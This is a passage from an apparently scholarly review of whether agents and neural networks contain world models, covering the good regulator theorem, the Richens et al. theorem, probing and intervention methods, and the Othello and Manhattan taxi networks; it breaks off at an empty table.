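Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, also treats knowledge as flexible and tied to use, but keeps the idea of representation. Someone explaining the geography of Lithuania at dinner might use a salt shaker for Vilnius, a pepper mill for Kaunas and a mug for Klaipėda. It would be pointless to ask whether the pepper mill really represents Kaunas apart from this use. Pesonen holds that representation in general depends on the inferences something lets a user draw for some purpose. Scientists often use strictly false models because leaving things out or distorting them makes it easier to understand what matters.

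Pesonen applies this to the mind. Psychologists commonly hold that schemas contain general expectations about familiar situations, while a mental model combines several schemas with other knowledge to simulate a particular event. A person planning a dinner party might combine what they know about kitchens, guests and roasting times to work out when to put the meat in the oven. People acquire such models by pursuing goals in their surroundings, and the models represent whatever matters for those goals. A model can be more or less adequate for a purpose without referring to exactly one thing or having fixed conditions under which it is true.

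This account agrees with the schema thesis that knowing a domain does not require an accurate inner likeness of it. But it keeps explicit representations of objects and relations, which people can combine in new ways. The room network has no such representations. A cook needs something like them to imagine moving the clock from the door to the stove.

Pesonen's account explains competence better than it explains knowledge. Someone who thinks the sun travels round the earth can still tell the time from a sundial, so their model is adequate for that purpose, but we would hardly say they know how the sun and the earth move. For Pesonen, a model's errors are mismatches between what it leads a person to expect and what they observe, so a false part that never affects those expectations would not count as an error.

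### What the two accounts imply about machines

The choice between theories of belief affects which machines count as having beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss "language agents", programs that give a language model a written memory and a routine for making plans. In a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, several such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do and used their answers in its plans.

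On the dispositional theories of Stalnaker and Marcus, this agent has beliefs because it acts as if it were pursuing a goal in light of what it takes to be true. A much simpler program that learns from rewards could also have them. On Schwitzgebel's theory, the agent would be at most a borderline believer unless it was conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent easily satisfies Fodor's theory, though that theory might seem the most demanding. The agent's memory contains English sentences, which can be true or false and which affect what it does. A theory that defines belief by the detailed workings of human psychology might still exclude the agent.

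The written memory makes this case unusually easy for a representationalist to explain. But the file doesn't have to contain the expectations that parties need guests or that people like to be asked what they enjoy. The agent's language model can supply these, and it may have no separate entry for them, so the same dispute arises about the model.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models, considered on their own, have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs. They mainly doubt whether the models are stable enough, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps the varying answers all serve a steady goal, such as pleasing the user. Instability is a direct problem for a dispositional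 theory, on which a system with no steady tendencies has no beliefs. It also matters to representationalists, since a belief must guide behaviour as well as carry content. But Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the question easier to settle, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside the model.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider Grace Helton's argument that a believer must be able to change a belief when the evidence goes against it. Users generally cannot change a model's weights by talking to it. They answer that the model's temporary activity changes in response to what users write, so it may have passing beliefs even if its weights hold no lasting ones. Similarly, fixing "sofa" on in the room network changes the description of the bedroom but not the weights. A language model that accepts a correction in one conversation may therefore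 repeat the mistake in the next.

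## Arguments that competence requires an internal model

The schema thesis permits inner models but does not require them. Its opponents have mostly replied that a model best explains flexible behaviour. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that no system could behave well enough without one. The best-known attempts, from 1970 and 2025, both prove less about what is inside a system than their titles suggest.

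### Good regulators

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anything that keeps a system steady against disturbances must model that system. Such regulators include an airport's control tower and the centre in a cow's brain that regulates its blood temperature. Designers had treated building a model as one option among several. Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must model its environment to regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently.

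In Conant and Ashby's proof, the state of the system and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. In a greenhouse, for example, the weather and the gardener's use of the vents and heater determine the temperature. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which means roughly that they vary as little as possible. By this measure, a greenhouse that is always freezing is as well regulated as one that is always warm.

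The simplest optimal regulator takes one fixed action in each state of the system. Suppose that a gardener has already achieved the lowest possible entropy in the temperature, but on frosty nights sometimes turns on the heater and sometimes only shuts the vents, and these actions lead to different temperatures. The gardener could then lower the entropy by choosing more often whichever action leads to the more common temperature, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as low as possible. So all the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must have the same outcome, and we can simplify the regulator by keeping just one of them.

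This mapping from states to actions is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model, which is much less than the slogan suggests. A list of what to do in each kind of weather leaves out what would happen if the gardener did something else, which is what people usually want a model for. The mapping can even assign the same action to every state. If a greenhouse keeps a steady temperature as long as nobody touches it, the best gardener does nothing whatever the weather, and this too would count as a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection. According to *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the proof shows that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it, but it does not show that the regulator does this internally.

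Conant and Ashby acknowledge some of these limits. They allow that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. They also note that "model" has so many possible definitions that one might seem able to prove almost anything by choosing a suitable one. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They argue that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator in a model-like way.

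### Recovering probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, which applies to an environment with finitely many states. The agent always knows which state it is in, always has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and these probabilities never change. For example, when a delivery robot in the lobby (state s) presses a lift button (action a), it might reach the third floor (state s′) with probability P = 0.7 and otherwise end up on another floor.

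Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error. Such a model is enough to predict where any course of action is likely to lead. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that other researchers use the term more loosely.

A simple goal in this setting is to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding an engineer.

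The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent and deterministic. To count as competent, the agent must have, for every goal up to some depth n, a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. A deterministic agent always does the same thing given the same goal and history.

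To find out what the delivery robot's choices reveal about the lift, an investigator offers it two incompatible goals. Each involves ten trips in which the robot goes to the lobby, presses the button and later returns. For the first goal, the robot must start by flashing its light and then reach the third floor at most r times. For the second, it must start by sounding its horn and then reach the third floor more than r times. The robot's first action therefore shows which goal it has chosen, so the investigator does not need to watch the trips.

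The investigator starts with r = 0 and increases it by one each time. At first the robot should sound its horn, because it is almost certain to reach the third floor more than zero times. If P is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is about 65 per cent, but the chance of more than seven is only about 38 per cent. The best possible robot therefore switches to its light at r = 7, and dividing 7 by the ten trips gives an estimate of 0.7 for P. A robot with δ = 0.1 must also switch at 7. One with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, because it can choose the less likely goal when the two chances are fairly close.

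By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the investigator can recover the whole model. Richens and colleagues prove that the error for each probability satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Here P is the true probability, P̂ is the estimate, n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent and δ is its failure rate. Ten trips make a goal of depth 21, since each trip adds two steps to the initial signal. For the lift, with P = 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

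| Greatest depth (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Therefore, even a robot with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must carry fairly accurate information about the lift, if it can maintain that rate on very long goals. The bound is a weaker constraint for rare events. If the lift breaks down once in a hundred trips, a robot with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 could make choices consistent with a breakdown rate of zero.

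### Short-sighted and unreliable agents

An agent that cares only about its next step does not need to know these probabilities. If the robot only has to reach the third floor on its next move, it needs to know which button is most likely to take it there, but not how likely that is. If all the buttons had the same effect, any choice would be optimal whether P was 0.1 or 0.9. Richens and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that such an agent's choices put no limit on what the probabilities could be.

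The theorem is therefore compatible with Watt's governor, which responds only to the engine's present speed. It counts against Brooks's wider hope that all intelligent behaviour could emerge without a model, if "model" is used in the sense Richens and colleagues give it. They conclude that any agent trained to pursue varied, long-term goals must learn such a model.

Few real agents are likely to be as uniformly competent as the theorem requires, because a single goal at which an agent always fails makes its δ equal to 1. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone will do worse than δ allows at some goal, perhaps a very deep one. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also covers agents that remember what they have already done, but this proof does not. Even so,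 the proof supports the plausible idea that real agents know some parts of their environment much better than others. Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. They argue that where an agent fails the check, a model fitted to its behaviour will differ from the real environment.

Richens and colleagues tested how well their method works when agents break the assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement through it. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 when the maximum goal depth was raised from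 10 to 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because those agents contained little accurate information to recover.

However, these agents were built to use explicit models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training and used them to plan, although the procedure had access only to the agent's choices. The experiments therefore show that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but not that agents built without models acquire them.

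### Carrying information and having a model

Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's policy, which specifies what it would do given any goal and any history. Two agents with the same policy therefore yield the same model, however different they are inside. A vast table, like Block's, that listed the best action for every combination of state, goal and progress so far would satisfy the theorem. Its entries for the robot's first action would be "horn" for r from 0 to 6 and "light" for r from 7 to 10. An observer could work out from these eleven entries that P is about 0.7, but none of them contains that number, and the machine never compares them. Similarly, an observer could recover the order of the five ranked items from a learner's choices, whether the learner stored a strength for each item or an entry for each pair.

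The theorem does have implications for what is inside the agent. The robot has to choose its goal before the first trip, so it cannot wait to see what the lift does and use the world as its own model. Something in the robot must already make its choices fit the value of P. A defender can say that this is all it means to contain a model. Since an agent's choices depend on its internal activity, any information in the choices must also be in that activity in some form. The information is also detailed enough to simulate the environment, unlike the mapping that Conant and Ashby describe. It also does not exist only in an observer's interpretation. Richens and colleagues note that one can attribute beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts purely at random, but one could not recover the true probabilities from such an agent's choices.

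A critic can accept all this and reply that it describes only the agent's competence in its domain. Anyone who understands how the lift behaves should know whether "more than six" is a better bet than "more than seven". The theorem assumes competence at many such choices and shows how much information about the environment this competence involves. That is a substantial result, but it does not identify anything inside the robot that stands for the lift's reliability. The robot's choices could carry information about the lift in the way a tree's rings carry information about its age, without the robot representing that information.

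The critic is right if representation requires use by the system itself. Richens and colleagues do not claim to have shown such use. They say their theorem does not establish how the agent uses the model, for example whether it plans with it, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. The published conference version is titled *General agents need world models*, but the proof does not support either "need" or "contain" if those words imply that the agent relies on a separate model.

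The critic will probably ask for evidence that changing an internal state changes the agent's choices in the right way. Richens and colleagues warn that this test may be circular, because only an agent that already has a causal model would respond consistently to such changes. But the experimenter can test whether the agent responds consistently without assuming that it will.

A better argument for the defender concerns storage. With only two states and two actions, there are more than 2,000 sequences of two simple goals, and any combination of them can form a set of alternatives. No real agent could store a separate answer for every goal in a rich environment. It would have to use the same internal states for many goals, as Ben uses one link to understand ten sentences. This is a good reason to expect organised structure inside a capable agent, but the theorem does not establish that structure,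 because it places no limit on the agent's size. The shared structure also need not include an explicit list of probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot fully observe their environment. Its discussion of the proof also helps the critic. Once the robot has chosen between its light and its horn, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it will eventually reach the lobby and nothing penalises delay. The goals require "reasoning" only for the first choice. If the robot cannot tell which floor it is on, it may even achieve its goal without knowing it. Cifuentes adds that the result can fail when the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world. For example, an agent that always observes the same thing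 could be optimal at such goals without knowing any of the probabilities.

### What an agent has to remember

Richens and colleagues give an agent different goals and compare its choices, while other work from 2026 argues more directly about what is inside the agent. The agents in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) receive no explicit label for their task and have only their own past to go on, so any information they have about the world must be in their memory. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent with incomplete observations must keep certain distinctions in its memory if it does well on average at a suitable set of prediction tests. The result holds even if the agent fails some of the tests and acts partly at random.

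Suppose a robot in a lobby bets on whether the lift will reach the third floor. The lobby looks the same every day, but on half the days the robot has passed a notice that the lift is under repair. Betting that the lift will reach the third floor wins 80 per cent of the time on ordinary days, while the opposite bet wins 80 per cent of the time on repair days. If the robot's memory is in the same state on both kinds of day, it has no basis for betting differently, so it will win only half its bets overall. If the robot consistently does better, its memory must differ between the two kinds of day.

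This kind of result shows that some internal structure is necessary, which Nayebi distinguishes from providing a procedure for recovering a model. The requirement depends on the tests, since a robot that never has to bet on the lift doesn't need to remember the notice. But where the requirement applies, it brings us much closer to a representation, because the robot's memory varies with the condition of the lift and this variation changes its bets in the right way.

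We still can't tell from this whether the memory of the notice has its own vehicle. Reading the notice might switch on a single unit that affects only bets about the lift, or it might slightly change thousands of units that also help the robot find its charger and avoid the stairs. Robots of both kinds could place the same bets, so we would have to examine their internal states to tell them apart.

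## How to test whether a trained network represents its domain

Researchers can examine every internal state of an artificial neural network without learning what those states represent, if anything. Large networks compute so many numbers that anyone looking for a match with some feature of the world has a good chance of finding one, even if the network does not use it. Researchers therefore need to test whether the network uses the match.

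### Layers and probes

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The units in the next layer do the same with the activations of the first, and so on until the last layer produces the output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the output, and usually nobody decides what the units between the input and the output should stand for.

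A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with its own weights. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a network that translates between English and French. To find out whether its first hidden layer carries information about the input language, researchers run many sentences through the network and record the layer's activations. They then train the probe to predict "English" or "French" from these activations alone, without changing the network. If the probe learns to predict the language accurately, the activations carry that information.

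### A definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, base a definition on this method. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world, W, is a real living room. A camera provides the observation function, α, which turns the state of the room into an image. The network, f, turns the image into commands for the motors. We can split f at an internal layer into two parts: f₁ turns the image into the layer's activity, Z, and f₂ turns that activity into commands. The layer contains a world model if a simple readout, g, can turn its activity into a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. For every state w of the room,

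g( f₁( α(w) ) ) = φ(w),

where φ is the function that takes the room itself to the description. In other words, reading the layer gives the same position that a person would mark on the plan after looking at the room. In practice the two need to agree only approximately.

Both g and φ have to be simple. Otherwise we could pick any function of the activations, call its result a description of the world, and find a world model in every network. Researchers usually require g to be linear, and φ should be something a person can understand.

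Li and colleagues' definition of a model is less demanding than the one Richens and colleagues use, because it covers only the state of the world and not the effects of actions. But it also excludes mere lookup tables, however accurate, so behaviour alone cannot show that a network meets it.

Li and colleagues add three conditions, each of which rules out a different false positive. One is that a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. This is hard to satisfy because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many things, including some geography. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of language models, but Li and colleagues say it would take more work to show that the models had learned this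 rather than received it with the data.

A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could read it from the network's output. If a network is trained to judge whether a review is favourable, it is unsurprising to find that judgement forming in its middle layers. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues reported the more interesting finding that a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked the writer's sentiment.

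Finally, a world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. When Radford's group fixed the sentiment unit at zero, the network generated negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the text was positive. The unit controlled the tone but did not determine each character, so the world model was causal but not complete.

### A network with an idle model

A very small network can meet every condition except the last. Imagine a hallway with a switch at each end, *a* and *b*, each of which is up (1) or down (0). The light is on when exactly one switch is up. The network receives the positions of the switches and has to report how many are up. It has three hidden units:

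- z₁ = a − b, or 0 if that is negative;
- z₂ = b − a, or 0 if that is negative;
- z₃ = a + b.

The output is 0 × z₁ + 0 × z₂ + 1 × z₃. A probe that adds z₁ and z₂ always gives the state of the light:

| a | b | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Probe (z₁ + z₂) | Light | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | on | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | on | 1 |
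| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | off | 2 |

No linear function of the input could compute whether the light is on. Raising either switch alone would have to add 1 to the result, so raising both would add 2, but the light is off when both are up. No linear function of the output could compute it either, because the light is on for the middle output value and off for the values on both sides. The model is therefore learned and emergent by the standard of linear readouts.

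If we change z₁ from 0 to 1 while both switches are down, the probe indicates that the light is on. The output is still 0 because the network gives z₁ and z₂ no weight, so it doesn't use the perfect model of the light that it contains.

We could not discover this by watching the network process ordinary inputs. On those inputs, the output is odd exactly when the light is on, so the probe's reading appears to control whether the output is odd or even. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the causal condition on patterns of activity that no ordinary input produces.

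A second network could produce the same four outputs and use its model. Let z₃ be a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and let the output be z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃. If we change z₁ from 0 to 1 while both switches are down, the output changes from 0 to 1, which is right for a hallway in which the light is on. If we make the same change while both switches are up, the output becomes 3, which is still an odd number but exceeds the number of switches. Interventions can put a network into a state that fits no possible situation, and it is then hard to say what the right output would be.

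Trained networks can also contain information that does not help with their task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on sentences that all had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property did not help with the task. Probes could sometimes still learn to predict the property from the networks' activity.

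### Controls on the probe

A probe is itself trained, so it may learn to solve the problem on its own. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a language model called ELMo. They also created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels. These random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

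| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task the three probes are almost equally accurate. But the large one can learn nearly any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is little evidence of what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change the conclusions drawn about the network. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

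A control probe must be able to use the same shortcuts as the real probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

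Random labels are an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74 per cent on them and so appeared unselective, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activity cannot encode a random labelling. Random labels also do not protect against a probe that detects the wrong feature. Yetman describes probes that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activity. The probes worked well at first, but some did worse than chance on negated versions of the statements. They had probably learned to detect some other feature that correlated with truth in the training examples.

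*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, takes high selectivity to mean that the activity encodes the property. Even if that is right, the hallway network shows that a network can encode a property without using it, and only an intervention can show whether it does use it.

### Interventions on activity

A common way to intervene is to find the direction in which activity changes when some feature of the input changes, and push the activity in that direction. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how language models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the models added a list of numbers to their activity, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while a model was about to answer "China", it tended to answer "Beijing" instead, and the same happened with other countries. The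 intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this is at best part of how the models find capitals.

When changing an internal state doesn't affect the output, the state may still matter, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Li and colleagues note that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can build and read a description of the world across several layers, so editing one layer leaves the old information in others. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a kitchen fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, and suggests rerunning the network with each possible cause removed in turn. If the output stays the same each time, either cause may be enough on its own or neither may matter, so researchers also have to remove both together.

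An intervention can also change more than the property being tested. If the same units carry information about two properties, a change in behaviour may be due to either. Jacqueline Harding suggests checking that probes for other properties still give the same readings after the intervention.

### Correspondences that a system exploits

Philosophers reached similar conditions by thinking about brains. Some theories explain representation partly by the way an inner map mirrors its subject. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus each respond to a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so their joint activity mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. But such correspondences are very common. Nicholas Shea holds that a correspondence counts toward representation only if the system uses it, as a rat would if it planned a route by letting activity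 spread from cell to cell before it moved. According to Artiga (2026), defenders of this approach hold that using such a correspondence is one of the main things that make a mechanism a clear case of representation.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) gives two requirements for a system to exploit a structural correspondence. First, later processing must be sensitive to the inner relations. In Shea's example, neurons differ slightly in colour and their shades happen to mirror something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they represent nothing. The idle units in the hallway network fail in the same way. Second, the correspondence must help to explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances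 between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids would not help to explain how the frog catches flies.

The second requirement is hard to apply to language models, because they deal only in text. A model's activity may mirror the relation between countries and their capitals, but it may also mirror how people use their names. The second match could explain the model's success, with the first as a by-product. Which match matters depends partly on the model's task, and Williams follows Shea in using the model's history to identify that task. Initial training rewards a model for predicting the next word. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, "Warsaw" would still be a good prediction of what people write about the capital, though it would be false. Many models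 are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters reward honest and helpful answers, the model's task comes to include getting the facts right.

Even a model trained only to predict text might do so by representing the facts. Williams proposes to test this by adjusting the model's activity in two ways, once to match the real capitals more closely and once to match the statistics of the text, and seeing which adjustment improves its performance more. The capitals and the statistics differ for countries such as Australia and Nigeria, whose names may well appear more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals.

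An experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues comes close. They used probes to find directions corresponding to latitude and longitude, then pushed the models' activity away from a city's correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. But the researchers did not try the same thing with the statistics of the text, and they scored the answers against the facts, although these models had learned only to predict words. Williams concludes that text-only models may well represent the real world, but that nobody has yet shown it. In both competing explanations, the model represents something, either geography itself or only writing about geography.

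### Yetman's argument about language models

Yetman argues that representations drive at least some of the behaviour of language models, but leaves open what those models represent. On this account, a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Unlike Shea, Yetman does not tie representation to success. A map of Toronto still represents the city even if its owner always holds it upside down and reliably gets lost.

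Yetman thinks the main alternative to representation is a lookup table, which cannot handle inputs it does not contain. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. They also rotated the whole system, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent on this version, though it can hardly have memorised the new pairs.

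This is good evidence against a table of memorised answers, but it does not show that the network represents its domain. The gear in the mechanical till also copes with new prices, arguably without representing the tax rate. Yetman agrees that behaviour alone cannot settle the question. A driver who collects her children from school by an unfamiliar route may have used a map, but she may instead have tried every road or kept turning right until she got there.

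The argument therefore rests on interventions. Yetman's main example is a network trained on the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Another example comes from work by Adly Templeton and colleagues on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened a pattern associated with brain science, the model's answer to which science is most interesting changed from physics to neuroscience. When they raised a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its original value, the model wrote about the bridge unprompted and even described itself as the bridge. Both patterns clearly affect what the model writes, but causal use also requires the output to change as it should if the state had the content researchers ascribe to it. A representation of a bridge should not make a system describe itself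 as one. The Othello result is more convincing because the rules of the game determine which moves fit the altered board.

### What a failed probe leaves open

Negative results are harder to interpret, because a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. Yetman explains this by comparing a linear probe to a child following the clues in a treasure hunt. If the child finds the treasure, an adult could too, but an adult might also find it when the child fails. A probe may also fail because researchers trained it to look for the information in the wrong terms. Linear probes of the Othello network failed to label pieces as black or white, but succeeded in labeling them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

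One remedy is to try a more powerful probe. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a probe with a hidden layer recovered no more than a linear probe from one group of networks, so the linear probe's poor results there were probably not due to its being linear. Another remedy is to check that the probe can succeed when the information is present. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) describes a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence. Probes could not find a number that governed how the sequence varied over time. Vakalis then trained the same kind of network on the same data with an extra output that had to predict this number, and a probe could read it. This showed that the data contained the information and that such a network could hold it in a form a probe can read. Even so, Vakalis calls this sort of failure a "decode null", meaning only that a particular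 probe found nothing above a chosen threshold. The network may still have held some information about the number.

More powerful probes bring back the opposite problem because, as Hewitt and Liang observe, a flexible enough probe with enough training can learn any task from a layer that preserves everything in the input. In the hallway, a probe with two hidden units of its own could work out the state of the light directly from the switches, and the network's model would then no longer count as learned. Belinkov reports that some researchers nevertheless recommend the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activity contains. That is reasonable for finding out what somebody could work out from the activity, but a simple probe is better for finding out what the network has ready for use.

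Since each unit in a network starts by computing a weighted sum, the next layer could easily perform a linear readout. Linear readability therefore comes close to explicitness in Kirsh's sense, which depends on how easily a user can extract the information. But it does not guarantee that the information has a vehicle of its own. For example, the learner that ranks five items has no vehicle for the fact that B comes before D, yet a linear probe can recover this fact by subtracting D's strength from B's.

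## Networks whose inner maps and behaviour come apart

A network that makes mistakes when playing a game or navigating a city may lack a good map of its domain, or it may have one but lose track of where it is. A network can also do well in familiar cases with hardly any map. Since 2022, researchers have found evidence for each possibility by training fairly small networks on domains whose structure they know exactly.

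### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player places a disc, all the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and others trained a network to predict the next move in a game from the list of moves so far. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can move. The researchers did not give it the rules or show it a board. They chose Othello because it is simpler than chess but still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

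Later researchers mostly studied the version trained on artificial games in which every move was chosen at random from the legal ones, so it learned to move legally but not to win. Moving legally is still hard because, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, a move's legality depends on discs across the whole board rather than on the previous move, and some of those discs may have changed colour several times.

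The first probes that recovered the board from the network's activity were not linear. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda found that linear probes work if discs are labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports almost perfect accuracy with this coding. It probably suits the network because the network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when discs are labelled this way.

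*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing a bird outside the window call out legal moves in your game, then finding that it has laid out two sorts of seeds to match the position on your board. To test whether the bird was using the seeds, you would have to move one and listen to the next call. Li's group did the equivalent when they edited the network's internal map of the board and its predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. The network therefore meets the condition of causal use for the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

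Researchers who analysed the network in 2024 found that it works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, though they could not rule out a single compact procedure running alongside them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to describe what makes individual units respond. Many units followed short rules that match the mechanics of the game, and intervening on those units changed the network's predictions as expected. Other parts of the computation were more spread out and did not reduce to such rules.

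The probes and edits show that the network represents the state of the board and uses it, while the local rules describe how it computes that state. The local rules are therefore compatible with a world model, though some people take them as evidence against one. A person can learn one rule about enclosed discs and apply it to every square and in every direction, but the network seems to have many partial versions of that rule. So although it represents the position explicitly, it probably has no explicit representation of the rules.

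### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tried the same idea on Manhattan. They took the starting points and destinations of real taxi rides and used them to generate routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The network never received a map and had to predict the next compass direction from the start, the destination and the directions so far, such as "N NW NE E".

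They trained one network on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths, as if traffic had slowed some streets, and one on random walks. All three networks almost always chose a legal turn, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of pairs of places that were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues thought that legal turns were weak evidence of a map, and illustrated this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board.

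They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The compression score measures whether the network accepts the same continuations after both routes. If two routes lead to different corners, some continuation should be legal after one but not the other, and distinction recall measures how many of these differences the network captures. Finally, they tested detours by forcing the taxi to take the legal turn the network ranked lowest.

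| | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
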